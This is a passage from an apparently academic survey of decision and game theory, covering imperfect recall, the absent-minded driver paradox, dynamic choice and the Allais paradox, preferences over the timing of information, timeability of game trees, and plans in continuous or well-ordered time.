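Two further results depend on perfect recall. First, a plan is best at the start if and only if it is *time consistent*, meaning that no other continuation has a higher expected utility at any information set the agent reaches. Second, the agent can test a plan one information set at a time, because if no change to a single act improves the plan, no larger change does either.

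Both can fail when she forgets. Suppose the manager leaves a key in a drawer or a locker at night, and by morning has forgotten which and has time to check only one. Finding the key in the drawer is worth 3, finding it in the locker is worth 2, and not finding it is worth 0. If she plans to leave it in the locker and look there, changing only where she leaves it or only where she looks means she won't find it, so no single change improves the plan. But leaving it in the drawer and looking there is better by 1. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure. They point out that the agent need not have a bad memory. A driver may remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth.

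### Points as sets of possible courses of events

Trees came into game theory in two versions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the set of all possible outcomes of a game and had each move narrow it to a smaller set. Kuhn used a graph, with points joined by lines, no loops and one point marked as the root. His version is easier to draw and became the standard one. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (Rapsch, 2024) returns to the older idea, as *Trees and Decisions* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2003) did.

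Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object to the graph because its points are abstract objects that have no role in decision theory. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, and a point in a graph is neither a state nor an outcome, nor a set of either. They therefore identify each point with the set of complete courses of events that are still possible there. The manager's tree has six courses, since each of the three dispositions can occur with or without a service. The root is the set of all six. If the machine is of the kind that never fails, the next point is a set of two courses, one with a service and one without. Her choice then leaves a single course. A complete course of events can serve as a state, because she is uncertain which one is actual, and also as an outcome, because it includes everything that happens to her.

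Moving forward through such a tree means losing possibilities. The economist David Kreps gives the example of a diner who first picks a restaurant, and so a menu, and later picks one meal from it. Two conditions make a collection of sets behave this way. First, if two points share a course, one must contain the other, so separate branches never rejoin. Second, if one point lies strictly inside another, the larger must contain a third point that doesn't overlap with the smaller, so every step excludes something. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that a tree can be rewritten in terms of complete courses exactly when no two of its points have the same courses running through them. This condition excludes only points where nothing branches, which they consider irrelevant to decisions.

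Acts become sets as well. Without the test, "service" is the set of the three courses in which the manager services the machine. She can choose this set at any of three points, which together form her information set. With the test, she has three different acts of servicing, each available at one point.

On this account, an agent cannot meet the same choice twice on one path. If she picked a set of courses and later faced the same choice again, she would have chosen to postpone choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add a condition that forbids this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's trees also exclude repeated choices, because every point in an information set must have the same number of points before it. Kuhn ruled them out too, but Piccione and Rubinstein allowed them in order to study the consequences.

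### The absent-minded driver

Their driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). He knows that the two junctions look alike and that, on reaching one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. The two choice points therefore belong to one information set, although one comes after the other on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*.

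If his plan has to name a single act, he can exit and get 0 or continue and get 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that a driver who always continues passes both, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing to the motel. He wants to drop his plan, although he knew he would reach a junction and his preferences have not changed. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have left at the first junction, so he must be there now and ought to continue.

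Letting him toss a coin at each junction improves his prospects. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps only because of the absentmindedness. In trees without it, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, so some pure act is always at least as good as a mixture. Here, the driver's probability is multiplied by itself on the way to the motel, which produces the square. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) generalises the point by showing that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent amounts to maximising a polynomial, and that a decision problem with imperfect recall can represent any such task.

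The conflict remains, however. Let α be the probability, as the driver sees it at a junction, that this is the first one. If he reconsiders p, its value seems to be

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

since from the second junction he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. On his plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so α = 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. With that value the formula is highest at p = 1/3, half the probability he had planned. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and from the bar that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he started with.

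Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver's review contains a mistake. At a junction he can decide only what to do there. He can't decide what he does at the other one, where he isn't, though he knows that he reasons in the same way at both. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other junction as given, and ask whether a different act here would be an improvement. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction:

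- If he exits here, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, and 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues here, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first junction and gets 1 from the second, and 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves and proved that the best plan passes the test in every problem of this kind.

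They were not persuaded that it is the only correct one. In their answer to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should assume that he won't do the same at the next, in identical circumstances. They also stress the version without coins, where the reply gives no answer because exiting looks better if he plans to continue, and continuing looks better if he plans to exit. A forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* makes the same observation and asks why the driver doesn't remember or recompute the plan he made in the bar, and follow it. Following that plan is close to updateless choice.

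In their closing remarks, Piccione and Rubinstein identify what seems to be the source of the trouble. "Being at the second junction" is not a state of nature, because whether the driver gets there depends on what he does at the first. The review holds α at 3/5 while varying p, which is another form of the manager's mistake with the columns "runs" and "fails". Nobody in the debate disputes that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best rule for a driver who must use one rule at both junctions, and Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They disagree with their critics over whether a theory of choice at the junction has to yield the same rule.

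The reply leaves a smaller puzzle. In the bar the trip is worth 4/3, but at a junction the driver expects 8/5, although he knew he would get there. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives a simpler example of the same effect. A passenger buys a $30 ticket at every stop, and each ticket pays $100 if his journey ends at C. At the first stop his chance of reaching C is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. Half the time he gets to a second stop, where the chance is 1/2 and a ticket gains $20 on average. Buying at every stop therefore gains $5 on average, although buying only at the first stop loses $5. The calculation behind the driver's 8/5 likewise counts each trip's payoff once for every junction he reaches, although he receives it only once.

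Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox comes from this way of counting. The alternative gives each trip its ordinary probability and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip, which brings the value at a junction back to 4/3. But on the plan with p = 2/3, α becomes 2/3, and half of that comes from trips that end at the first exit. A driver told that he is at the first junction would have to expect to exit with probability 1/2, although his device makes him exit one time in three. Piccione and Rubinstein add that he would accept losing bets. Suppose a journey is equally likely to have one stop or two, and at each stop he is offered a bet that pays him $1.10 if the journey has one stop and loses him $1 if it has two. He would always accept, and he would lose twice on the longer journey, so his average loss would be 45 cents per journey.

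Itzhak Gilboa offers another solution, a different tree that treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach a junction first. Neither agent acts twice, and *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) proves that this version fits a formal tree with perfect recall. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) concludes that an information set that a path crosses twice is only one possible model of the story. Piccione and Rubinstein show that Gilboa's model has its own flaw. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, the average payoff is 2, but no plan gives the real driver that payoff, because he cannot tell which agent he is.

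### One plan or a series of choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and based his theory on the first. A person who follows it considers every plan open to her and chooses one, which leaves her nothing more to decide. Each plan then counts as a single act, and any tree reduces to a table with one row for each plan. The table for the manager with the full test has eight rows and three columns. The row "service only if it would help" has costs of 100, 10 and 0, with an average of 13, the same average that we get by backward induction. Savage admitted that, taken to its extreme, the proverb would require a person to choose a detailed policy for the rest of her life. He thought this was ridiculous, and it was one reason for his interest in smaller problems.

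For an agent with perfect recall who maximises expected utility, the table and the tree always recommend the same acts. But must a rational agent be like that? A well-known argument says that she must, and that the reason lies in how plans relate to later choices. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, presents the version by the philosopher Edward McClennen, who isolated three premises:

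- *Dynamic consistency*: the plans that are acceptable at a later choice point are those that were acceptable at the start and that the agent can still carry out, if there are any.
- *Separability*: what is acceptable at a choice point is the same as it would be if the tree began there.
- *Plan reduction*: a plan is acceptable exactly when the overall lottery it leads to is acceptable, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

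Together they imply the *independence axiom*, the central assumption of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if lottery A is better than lottery B, then a given chance of A, with lottery C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

A pair of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais illustrates the premises. Many people prefer 1 million for certain to a lottery that gives 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Many of the same people prefer a 0.10 chance of 5 million to a 0.11 chance of 1 million. No utilities fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

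Each pair of options can be represented as a decision tree. The agent has a 0.89 probability of receiving a fixed prize and a 0.11 probability of reaching a choice point, where she can take 1 million for certain or a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11. If the fixed prize is 1 million, her two plans give the first pair of lotteries. If it is nothing, they give the second pair. Plan reduction implies that someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the sure million in the first tree and the gamble in the second. Dynamic consistency implies that she carries out these plans. But at the choice point she can no longer receive the fixed prize, and her remaining options are the same in both trees, so separability requires her to make the same choice in both. This contradicts her plans, so she has to give up her preferences or one of the premises.

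Peter Hammond argued for expected utility along similar lines in the late 1980s, calling his approach *consequentialism*. His premises concern behaviour rather than plans. An agent must have a rule for behaving in every finite decision tree, her behaviour at a choice point must depend only on the part of the tree that remains, and the same consequences must be acceptable in any two trees that offer the same range of consequences. These premises imply independence, and adding continuity gives expected utility. If only consequences matter, the premises seem hard to reject, because a prize the agent can no longer win is not a consequence of anything she can still do.

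Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this assumes the point at issue. Someone with Allais's preferences doesn't evaluate each branch on its own, so nobody should expect her to forget the other branches once she has passed them. In the second tree she has already borne a 0.89 chance of getting nothing, and that risk still affects how she sees the gamble. In Machina's example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. On Hammond's view, the same preference would make her toss again after the first toss. She doesn't, because the losing child has had a fair chance. Hammond's defender can answer that "winning a fair toss" should be part of the outcome. Machina's view also has the odd implication that two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently because one of them came through a gamble that is now over.

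Agents who keep separability can instead be *sophisticated* choosers, who predict what they will do at each later choice point and pick the best plan among those they will actually carry out. The economist Robert Strotz discussed such choosers in the 1950s. Suppose a sophisticated chooser would take the sure million at the choice point. In the second tree, she then knows that she will end up with a 0.11 chance of 1 million, although at the start she prefers a 0.10 chance of 5 million. She would pay to have the sure million removed from her options, or to make her choice before finding out whether she had reached the choice point. Unlike in the manager's test, free information is bad for her here, because she will not follow the plan that would make the best use of it.

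McClennen defended *resolute* choice. The resolute agent adopts the plan to gamble and carries it out because it was her plan, even though she would have taken the sure million if the tree had begun at that point. Like Machina's agent, she gives up separability, but she does so because of the plan rather than the past risk. She does not need to restrict her own options. It is hard to explain, however, why she should pass over what she would otherwise prefer when nobody is holding her to the plan and the other outcomes are out of reach.

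A *naive* chooser does worst, because she adopts the plan she likes best without predicting that she will abandon it. Faria describes how others can exploit her. She pays a small fee to exchange one plan for another, changes her mind at the next choice point, and pays again to get the original plan back. This is a strong argument against acting without foresight, but it does not prove that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, because the other two choosers never pay twice. A sophisticated chooser refuses the first exchange because she foresees that she would reverse it. A resolute chooser pays for the first exchange, which gets her the plan she prefers, and refuses the second.

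### When the date of the news matters

Plan reduction removes time from the problem by treating two plans as equal if they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if the agent learns the result tonight under one and next year under the other. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory that drops this premise and keeps the other two.

In a simple case with two periods, their recursion starts at the end, like backward induction. The agent averages the final utilities over everything that remains uncertain in the later period, applies a function φ to that average, and then averages the results over everything that she learns in the earlier period:

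V = average over early events of φ(average over late events of u)

Suppose a fair coin determines whether the final utility is 0 or 10, and φ squares its input. If someone tosses the coin early, there is no uncertainty left for the inner average, so φ applies to 0 and to 10 separately, and V = (0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50. If the toss is late, the inner average is 5, and V = 5² = 25. The prizes, the odds and the date of payment are the same, but this agent prefers to know early. Other functions give other attitudes:

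| Function φ | Early toss | Late toss | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 50 | 25 | Early |
| No change | 5 | 5 | None |
| Square root | 1.58 | 2.24 | Late |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If φ curves upward, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average, so V is higher when the possibilities are spread out before φ applies. If φ curves downward, the opposite holds, and if it is a straight line, the theory reduces to expected utility. News can also arrive in parts, as when an early hint is right three times out of four. The inner average is then 7.5 after a good hint and 2.5 after a bad one. With the squaring function, V is (56.25 + 6.25) ÷ 2 = 31.25, which is between the values for a late and an early toss.

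People care about when they get news for two kinds of reason. In Faria's example of a practical reason, Anna has £50 for two dinners and a ticket that may win her another £50. If the draw comes before the first dinner, she can order the expensive steak when she has won. An ordinary tree can represent this advantage because it gives her a choice point after the draw. In Faria's example of the second kind, Anna has left her car in a car park without checking the price. She will pay the same amount whenever she finds out, and nothing else depends on it, but she would rather enjoy her holiday first. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) mentions the similar case of a cheap lottery ticket that someone buys mainly for the hope of a million. The φ function can represent such attitudes even when the news does not help with any decision.

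The usual alternative is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "paid a lot after a carefree week" and "paid a lot after a miserable week" are different outcomes. This preserves plan reduction, and Faria concedes that no argument can completely rule it out. She objects that hope belongs to an option as a whole rather than to any one result, and that a theory that treats every motive as part of an outcome obscures what the motive is. For the manager's table, the fuller description seems good enough. A separate function is more useful when the same preference about dates applies to many different prizes, because the modeller can then specify it once, in φ.

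The agent solves her problem backward, so what she would choose at a later point doesn't depend on how she got there, and her plan takes that choice into account. Dynamic consistency and separability therefore hold, as Faria argues, and the agent can't be led through the double exchange in which the naive chooser pays two fees. The independence axiom holds within any one period and fails only for lotteries that combine uncertainty from different dates.

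Pope and Selten raise a different objection. As one outcome approaches certainty, the date at which the agent learns the result should gradually stop mattering. They prove that this is impossible if utility depends on the date and is also, for every date, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities at that date. When one outcome is certain, its utility would have to be the same for all dates, and then so would every average. They direct this argument at Kreps and Porteus, but it does not apply to the recursion with the squaring function, where the value of a late toss is the square of an average rather than an average. If the chance of the 10 is q, an early toss is worth 100q and a late one 100q². The difference, 100q(1 − q), disappears as q approaches 1.

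The recursion needs more from a tree than the definitions above provide. If a course of events records only what happens and not when, a toss followed by a wait contains the same two courses, heads and tails, as a wait followed by a toss. In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's representation, nothing branches at the wait, so it drops out and the two trees become one. Kreps and Porteus have to keep such points and assign each to a period, because φ applies at those points.

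## Playing a decision tree out in real time

An ordinary decision tree shows the order of moves but not how much time passes between them, which could be a second or a year. With several players, adding dates can reveal information that the tree's information sets are meant to exclude. If time is continuous, a complete plan may be consistent with many courses of events, or with none.

### Clocks and information sets

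*Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) begins with a small game for two players, here called Alice and Bob. A fair coin decides who goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether they went first, and a correct guess pays 1. Each player's two choice points, one for each result of the coin, belong to one information set. Neither player can tell whether they are going first or second, so each guesses correctly half the time, whatever their plans.

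Suppose an organiser runs this game by tossing the coin at noon, asking the first player at one minute past and the second at two minutes past. If the players know this schedule, Alice can tell from her watch whether she is first or second, and both players win every time. This is a different game, even though the organiser has followed the sequence in the tree exactly.

Many trees cause no such trouble. In Texas Hold'em poker every action is public, so players learn nothing more about the order of moves from a clock. In other games the organiser has to choose the times carefully. Suppose Alice plays only if a coin lands heads, and she goes before Bob, who isn't told the result. If the organiser asks Bob as soon as it is his turn, he can infer from the time how the coin fell. The organiser can prevent this by always asking him at two minutes past noon.

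An *exact timing* gives every point of a tree a date such that

- each point comes at least one unit of time after the point before it;
- all points in the same information set have the same date.

The minimum gap prevents the organiser from asking Alice and Bob simultaneously. Asking them simultaneously might seem a fair solution in the original game, but Jakobsen and colleagues describe a variant in which the second player gets to guess only if the first guessed correctly, so the organiser has to hear one answer before asking for the other.

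We can test whether a tree has an exact timing by merging each information set into a single node and keeping the arrows that lead from each move to the next. The tree has an exact timing if and only if no path of arrows returns to its starting point. If an exact timing exists, each merged node has one date and every arrow leads to a later date, so no path can return to its start. Conversely, if no path returns to its start, we can date each node by the number of arrows on the longest path leading to it. An arrow from one node to another then makes the second date at least one unit later than the first, as the definition requires.

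In the guessing game, heads gives an arrow from Alice's information set to Bob's, and tails gives an arrow from Bob's to Alice's. Together they form a loop. Perfect recall is no protection, since Alice and Bob move only once each and have nothing to forget. (The absent-minded driver's tree fails the test too, because its two junctions merge into one node with an arrow to itself. A clock would tell him where he was.)

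### Hiding the order with a random start

Choosing the dates at random cannot hide the order completely. If the players could learn nothing about the order from the clock, the date of Alice's question would have the same probabilities after heads as after tails, and therefore the same average. The same would be true of Bob's. But Alice's average date must be at least one unit earlier than Bob's after heads and at least one unit later after tails, so the two averages cannot both stay the same.

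What random dates can do is make the leak small. The organiser has N periods and picks a number i from 1 to N − 1, with all of them equally likely. She asks the first player in period i and the second in period i + 1. A player whose question comes in period 1 must be first, and one whose question comes in period N must be second. In any other period, first and second place are equally likely, and the clock is no help. Somebody therefore learns something only if i is 1 or N − 1, so the probability that neither player learns anything is

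(N − 3) ÷ (N − 1)

Alice is the one who learns her place in only half of the revealing cases, and in half of those she would have guessed correctly anyway. The clock therefore adds just 1 ÷ (2(N − 1)) to her chance of being right.

| Periods | Neither player learns anything | Alice guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.505 |

For the general case, Jakobsen and colleagues compare the joint probabilities of all the dates at which a player has moved so far, at different points of the same information set. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the guessing game with 101 periods, this distance is 0.01. A random schedule is an *ε-timing* if the distance is always below ε. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player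 moves at most m times, the clock can raise her expected payoff by at most m × ε. The main positive result is that every finite game with perfect recall has an ε-timing, however small ε is.

The difficulty is that keeping players from working out their roles by timing their moves can take very long. Suppose three players are randomly given the roles 1, 2 and 3, without being told which, and then move in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. The player with role 2 moves first and last, so she waits longer between her two moves than the other two players do put together. Starting at a random time doesn't hide her role, because she can time the interval. The organiser has to let the intervals vary so widely, from seconds to years, that a factor of two reveals little about her role. One of the paper's lemmas implies that the organiser must allow for at least 2^(1/(2ε)) periods. With ε = 0.05 this is 1,024.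 With ε = 0.01 it is about 1.1 × 10^15, which is more than 35 million years if a period lasts one second.

Players with three moves can compare the ratio of two intervals, players with four can make still finer comparisons, and hiding each further clue can require another exponential. For every number r, Jakobsen and colleagues construct a game with 16r + 3 players, none of whom moves more than 3r times, which needs at least

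2^(2^(...^(2^(1/ε))))

periods, with r twos in the tower, once ε is small enough. The game for r = 2 has 35 players with at most six moves each. A tower of two twos with 10 on top is already a number with 309 digits.

### Are untimeable trees about anything?

Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a tree without an exact timing cannot model any real strategic situation, since nobody could enforce its information sets. The economist Jörgen Weibull had earlier proposed an equivalent restriction. He considered trees with chronologically ordered information sets the natural setting for sequential equilibrium. This standard solution concept requires each player's plan to be best at every information set, given her beliefs there. Kreps and Garey Ramey had found a tree in which the concept makes a player respond to plans that conflict with her own beliefs, and such examples exist only when the information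 sets cannot be ordered chronologically. This is a good reason to check for an exact timing before applying a theorem, as game theorists already do with perfect recall.

The claim about real situations seems too strong, though. With 101 periods, the tree for the guessing game gives Alice a 50 per cent chance of being right, when her actual chance is 50.5 per cent, and few models are that accurate. The claim also depends on the players knowing when the game began. If Alice gets a telephone call and has no idea when the organiser tossed the coin, her watch doesn't help, because it can only measure the time between her own moves and she has only one. In practice she would have some idea, but that is the case of a random start with a large N again.

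Hiding the start time from players helps less when they move several times, as the game with three roles shows. Inaccurate clocks don't help much either. Even if the organiser can make every player's clock run fast or slow by up to some fixed factor, some games still need a tower of periods. She can time every game exactly only if the possible distortion grows without limit as the intervals get longer.

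Whether a tree is realistic depends on what the players can observe, which may include the date. Jakobsen and colleagues mention that researchers can compare two poker programs by erasing their memories and replaying the same hands with the roles reversed, which is impossible with people. Similarly, a program that cannot read the time could play the guessing game exactly as drawn. If the players can observe the date, the modeller should add a chance point at the root for the choice of schedule and put points with different dates in different information sets, which gives an ordinary tree for a slightly different game.

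### Plans without a next moment

In continuous time, there is always another moment between any two, so no moment has a next one. Modellers often use continuous time anyway because it makes the mathematics easier. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Emanuel Rapsch's 2025 thesis, adds a reason more closely related to decisions, which is that a model with separate dates assumes something prevents agents from acting between them. But a manager who can call the crew at nine or ten can usually also call at half past nine.

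Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's trees are general enough to represent play in real time, because a point need not have another point immediately before it. In 2003 the two warned that a course of events in such a tree may never "build up" out of consecutive decisions, and they left the problem to later work.

It is a real problem even for a single agent with a perfect memory. Suppose that at every moment from time zero onward she plays either 0 or 1, and that she plays 0 at time zero. Consider two plans for the moments after that:

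- play 1 if I have ever played 1 before, and otherwise 0;
- play 1 if I have never played 1 before, and otherwise 0.

Both plans are complete, since they specify an act for every possible past. If time comes in steps, each leads to exactly one course of action. The "ever" plan gives 0 at every step, because a first 1 would require an earlier 1. The "never" plan gives 0, then 1 at the next step, then 0 at every step after that.

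In continuous time, infinitely many courses of play fit the "ever" plan. The agent can still play 0 forever, but for any time u, she can also play 0 up to and including u and 1 at every later moment. Up to and including u, she has never played 1, so 0 is correct. At any moment t after u, she has already played 1 at all the moments between u and t, so 1 is correct. She therefore switches without ever breaking the plan. This is possible because only a first play of 1 would break the plan, and there is no first moment at which she plays 1. Rapsch gives a version with two players who follow this plan together.

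No course fits the "never" plan. Suppose the agent plays 1 at some time t after zero. The plan allows this only if she has not played 1 before t. But then she had not played 1 before t/2 either, so she broke the plan by not playing 1 at t/2. Suppose instead that she never plays 1. Then she breaks the plan at time 1, for example, because she has not played 1 before then and the plan requires her to play it.

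One response is to exclude awkward courses of action by requiring that whatever the agent does at a moment continue for at least a short time afterwards. The "ever" plan then has just one outcome again. She can't play 0 at u and 1 immediately after it, and if she started playing 1 exactly at u, no earlier 1 would justify it. But the rule leaves the simple plan "play 1 at time zero and 0 at every later moment" without any outcome, and it doesn't help the "never" plan.

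Another response is to exclude awkward plans, for instance by requiring a plan to react only after some delay. This can restore unique outcomes, but some complete plans then no longer count as plans. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* objects that such a restriction makes the acts available now depend on what the agent will decide later. At time t/2 the agent with the "never" plan is free to play 0 or 1. The problem arises only when her act is combined with what she would do at all the other moments, and anyone who forbids the combination has to specify which of the acts she was not free to choose.

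### Well-ordered time

A better approach is to ask which trees are safe for every plan. In later work, which *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* restates and extends to random events, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger answered this with conditions on the order of the points alone. In ordinary words, there are three of them:

- After every choice point, each way of continuing has a next point. (Their term is weakly up-discrete.)
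- If a sequence of points has no last member and the course of events is not yet complete, at least one way of continuing has a first point. (Coherent.)
- No two different points come directly after the same sequence without a last member. (Regular.)

The last two conditions, Coherence and Regularity, matter only when infinitely many moves come before another one. Suppose an agent moves at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and then again at time 1. She has no last move before time 1. Coherence ensures that something can follow this infinite series of moves. Regularity ensures that the tree doesn't divide at the end of the series, where nobody has a choice and no plan could determine which branch to take.

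Every combination of plans has at least one outcome, whichever point the players start from, if and only if the first two conditions hold. If the third also holds, there is always exactly one outcome. The tree of the agent who plays 0 or 1 in continuous time fails the first condition because there is no next point after time zero, whatever she does then.

The three conditions also imply that the points on a path are *well-ordered*, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has an earliest member. The dates 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered. So are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., 1, even though infinitely many of them come before the last. The dates 0, ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 are not, because those after 0 have no earliest member. Continuous time is not well-ordered for the same reason.

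*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* applies this to models that describe a course of events by what the agents do at each date, which Rapsch calls the action-path formulation. He proves that if the time axis is well-ordered, plans in such a model always determine a unique outcome. The converse also holds if there is some real choice at every date. He calls the condition "essentially" well-ordered time because dates at which nobody could have a choice don't count.

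If the time axis is well-ordered, the agents' plans determine exactly one course of events. Suppose two different courses both fit the same plans. Then there is an earliest date at which they differ. The agents have the same past up to that date, so their plans give the same acts there, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that a course fitting the plans exists. If the plans failed to settle what happens at some date, there would be an earliest such date. Everything before it would be settled, so the plans would settle that date as well. The argument fails for the "ever" and "never" plans only because in continuous time there need not be an earliest date at which anything happens.

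One existing model of decisions in continuous time appears to be an exception. After every act, each agent chooses a strictly positive period in which she will do nothing. She decides again when that period ends, so she always has a next decision, although it can fall at any real-valued time. Because of this model, *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) called well-ordered time sufficient but not necessary. Rapsch's thesis is stricter. Once all the agents have chosen their waiting times, time passes without ruling out any possibilities, which his action-path models do not allow, and he doubts that this really describes interaction in continuous time. His doubt seems fair if agents are supposed to be free to react at any moment, but the model seems to suit an agent who does commit herself to waiting.

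The restriction applies only to what agents do. The temperature of the manager's machine can vary continuously and at random, because no agent's plan has to determine it. In Rapsch's model, a single draw at the start selects one decision tree from a *forest*, which has a separate tree for every way outside events could go. The agents gradually learn which tree they are in.

But the manager may want to switch the machine off the instant its temperature reaches 90 degrees. If she can act only on a grid of dates fixed in advance, that instant will usually fall between two of them. A finer grid shortens the possible delay, but even with a date every second she may be almost a second late. No fixed well-ordered grid includes every instant at which the temperature might reach 90, so the plan she wants is at best a limit of plans that the theory can handle.

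### Several moves at one instant

In 1989, Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe based a theory of games in continuous time on such limits. They treated continuous time as discrete time with an infinitely fine grid. In their theory, the outcome of the players' plans is the limit of the outcomes those plans produce on finer and finer grids. They allow only plans for which this limit exists and is the same for every sequence of grids.

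Taking limits works well for the "ever" plan. The agent plays 0 throughout on every grid, so she plays 0 throughout in the limit, and the other courses of action disappear. But taking the limit of her act at each moment fails for the "never" plan. On a grid with steps of length h, she plays 1 between h and 2h. As h shrinks, this interval moves toward zero, and any fixed moment after zero ends up to the right of it. The limit is therefore 0 at every moment, which leaves out the one time she plays 1 and so breaks the plan.

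*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* describes the same loss with two players. Alice and Bob both play 1 at first and then switch to 0 for good. On the nth grid, Alice switches at time 2^(−n) and Bob at twice that time, so he can see her switch before he does. As n grows, both switching times approach zero, and in the limit both players play 1 at time zero and 0 at every later time. The limit doesn't show that Alice switched first or that Bob saw it. It also has no moment at which they switch, because at any time after zero they have already switched.

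Rapsch fixes this by giving every instant room for a sequence of moves. In his *vertically extended* time, a date is a pair (t, k), where t is the clock time and k is a position within that instant. Dates are ordered first by clock time, then by position. The positions are well-ordered, starting with 0, 1, 2 and continuing beyond all the whole numbers, because a well-ordered grid can have infinitely many dates before another date.

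When moves on finer and finer grids converge to the same clock time, Rapsch places them one above another at that instant, in their original order, instead of letting them coincide. He calls this *tilting convergence*. In the limit, Alice plays 1 at (0, 0) and 0 from (0, 1) onward. Bob plays 1 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 from (0, 2) onward, so he still switches after she does, with no clock time between them. The agent with the "never" plan plays 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 0 from then on, as she did on every grid.

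The extended axis still contains the continuum of clock times, so it is not well-ordered and therefore doesn't make every plan in continuous time safe. But it provides a place to record the limits of models that are safe. The thesis builds a further kind of model on this axis, in which the measurability conditions of probability theory partly take over the tree's role.

The extra positions are most useful in *timing games*, where each player decides only when to stop, and stopping is final. In many of these games, each player would like to stop just before the others. Suppose two players can grab a single prize worth 1. A player who grabs it alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing, but if both grab at once, each loses 1. On a grid of dates, one equilibrium has each player grab with probability 1/2 at every date until somebody does. Grabbing then yields 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0 on average,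 and waiting is also worth 0, so neither player can do better. At each date, the first player grabs alone with probability 1/4, the second grabs alone with probability 1/4, both grab with probability 1/4, and the contest continues with probability 1/4. Since the three ways of finishing are equally likely at every date, each has probability 1/3 overall.

As the grid gets finer, the contest takes less clock time, and in the limit it ends at time zero. But independent draws at a single instant cannot reproduce the result. The prize is certain to be taken only if at least one player grabs it with probability 1, and if both do, they always collide. With extended time, the players can play exactly as they did on the grid, each grabbing with probability 1/2 at (0, 0), then at (0, 1) if neither has grabbed, and so on. The probability that the contest is still open after k positions is (1/4)^k.

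Economists already knew how to find equilibria of this kind. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, and later Frank Riedel and Jan-Henrik Steg, calculated the players' payoffs directly from their strategies, using formulas justified by imagining an infinitely fine grid. Rapsch objects that this skips a step, because the formulas give payoffs without specifying what happens in the game. The earlier models also give each player a separate strategy for every situation from which the game might continue, so they need a condition to keep those strategies consistent. In Rapsch's version, each player has one plan, and the plans lead to a definite outcome that determines the payoffs. He recovers the earlier symmetric equilibrium, now with the randomising spread over the positions above a single clock time. His model allows any finite number of players.

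## Deriving the order of moves from who knows what

To build a decision tree, a modeller puts the moves in order and then marks what each agent knows. The *intrinsic model*, which the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1971 and returned to in 1975, has no preset order of moves. The modeller states what each agent knows, then checks whether the moves could come in an order that would let them know it.

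### The parts of the model

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, set out the model and extend it to games. It consists of

- a set of decision-makers, each of whom acts exactly once;
- a set of acts for each decision-maker;
- a set of states of nature;
- an *information field* for each decision-maker, which contains the events he or she can tell apart when acting.

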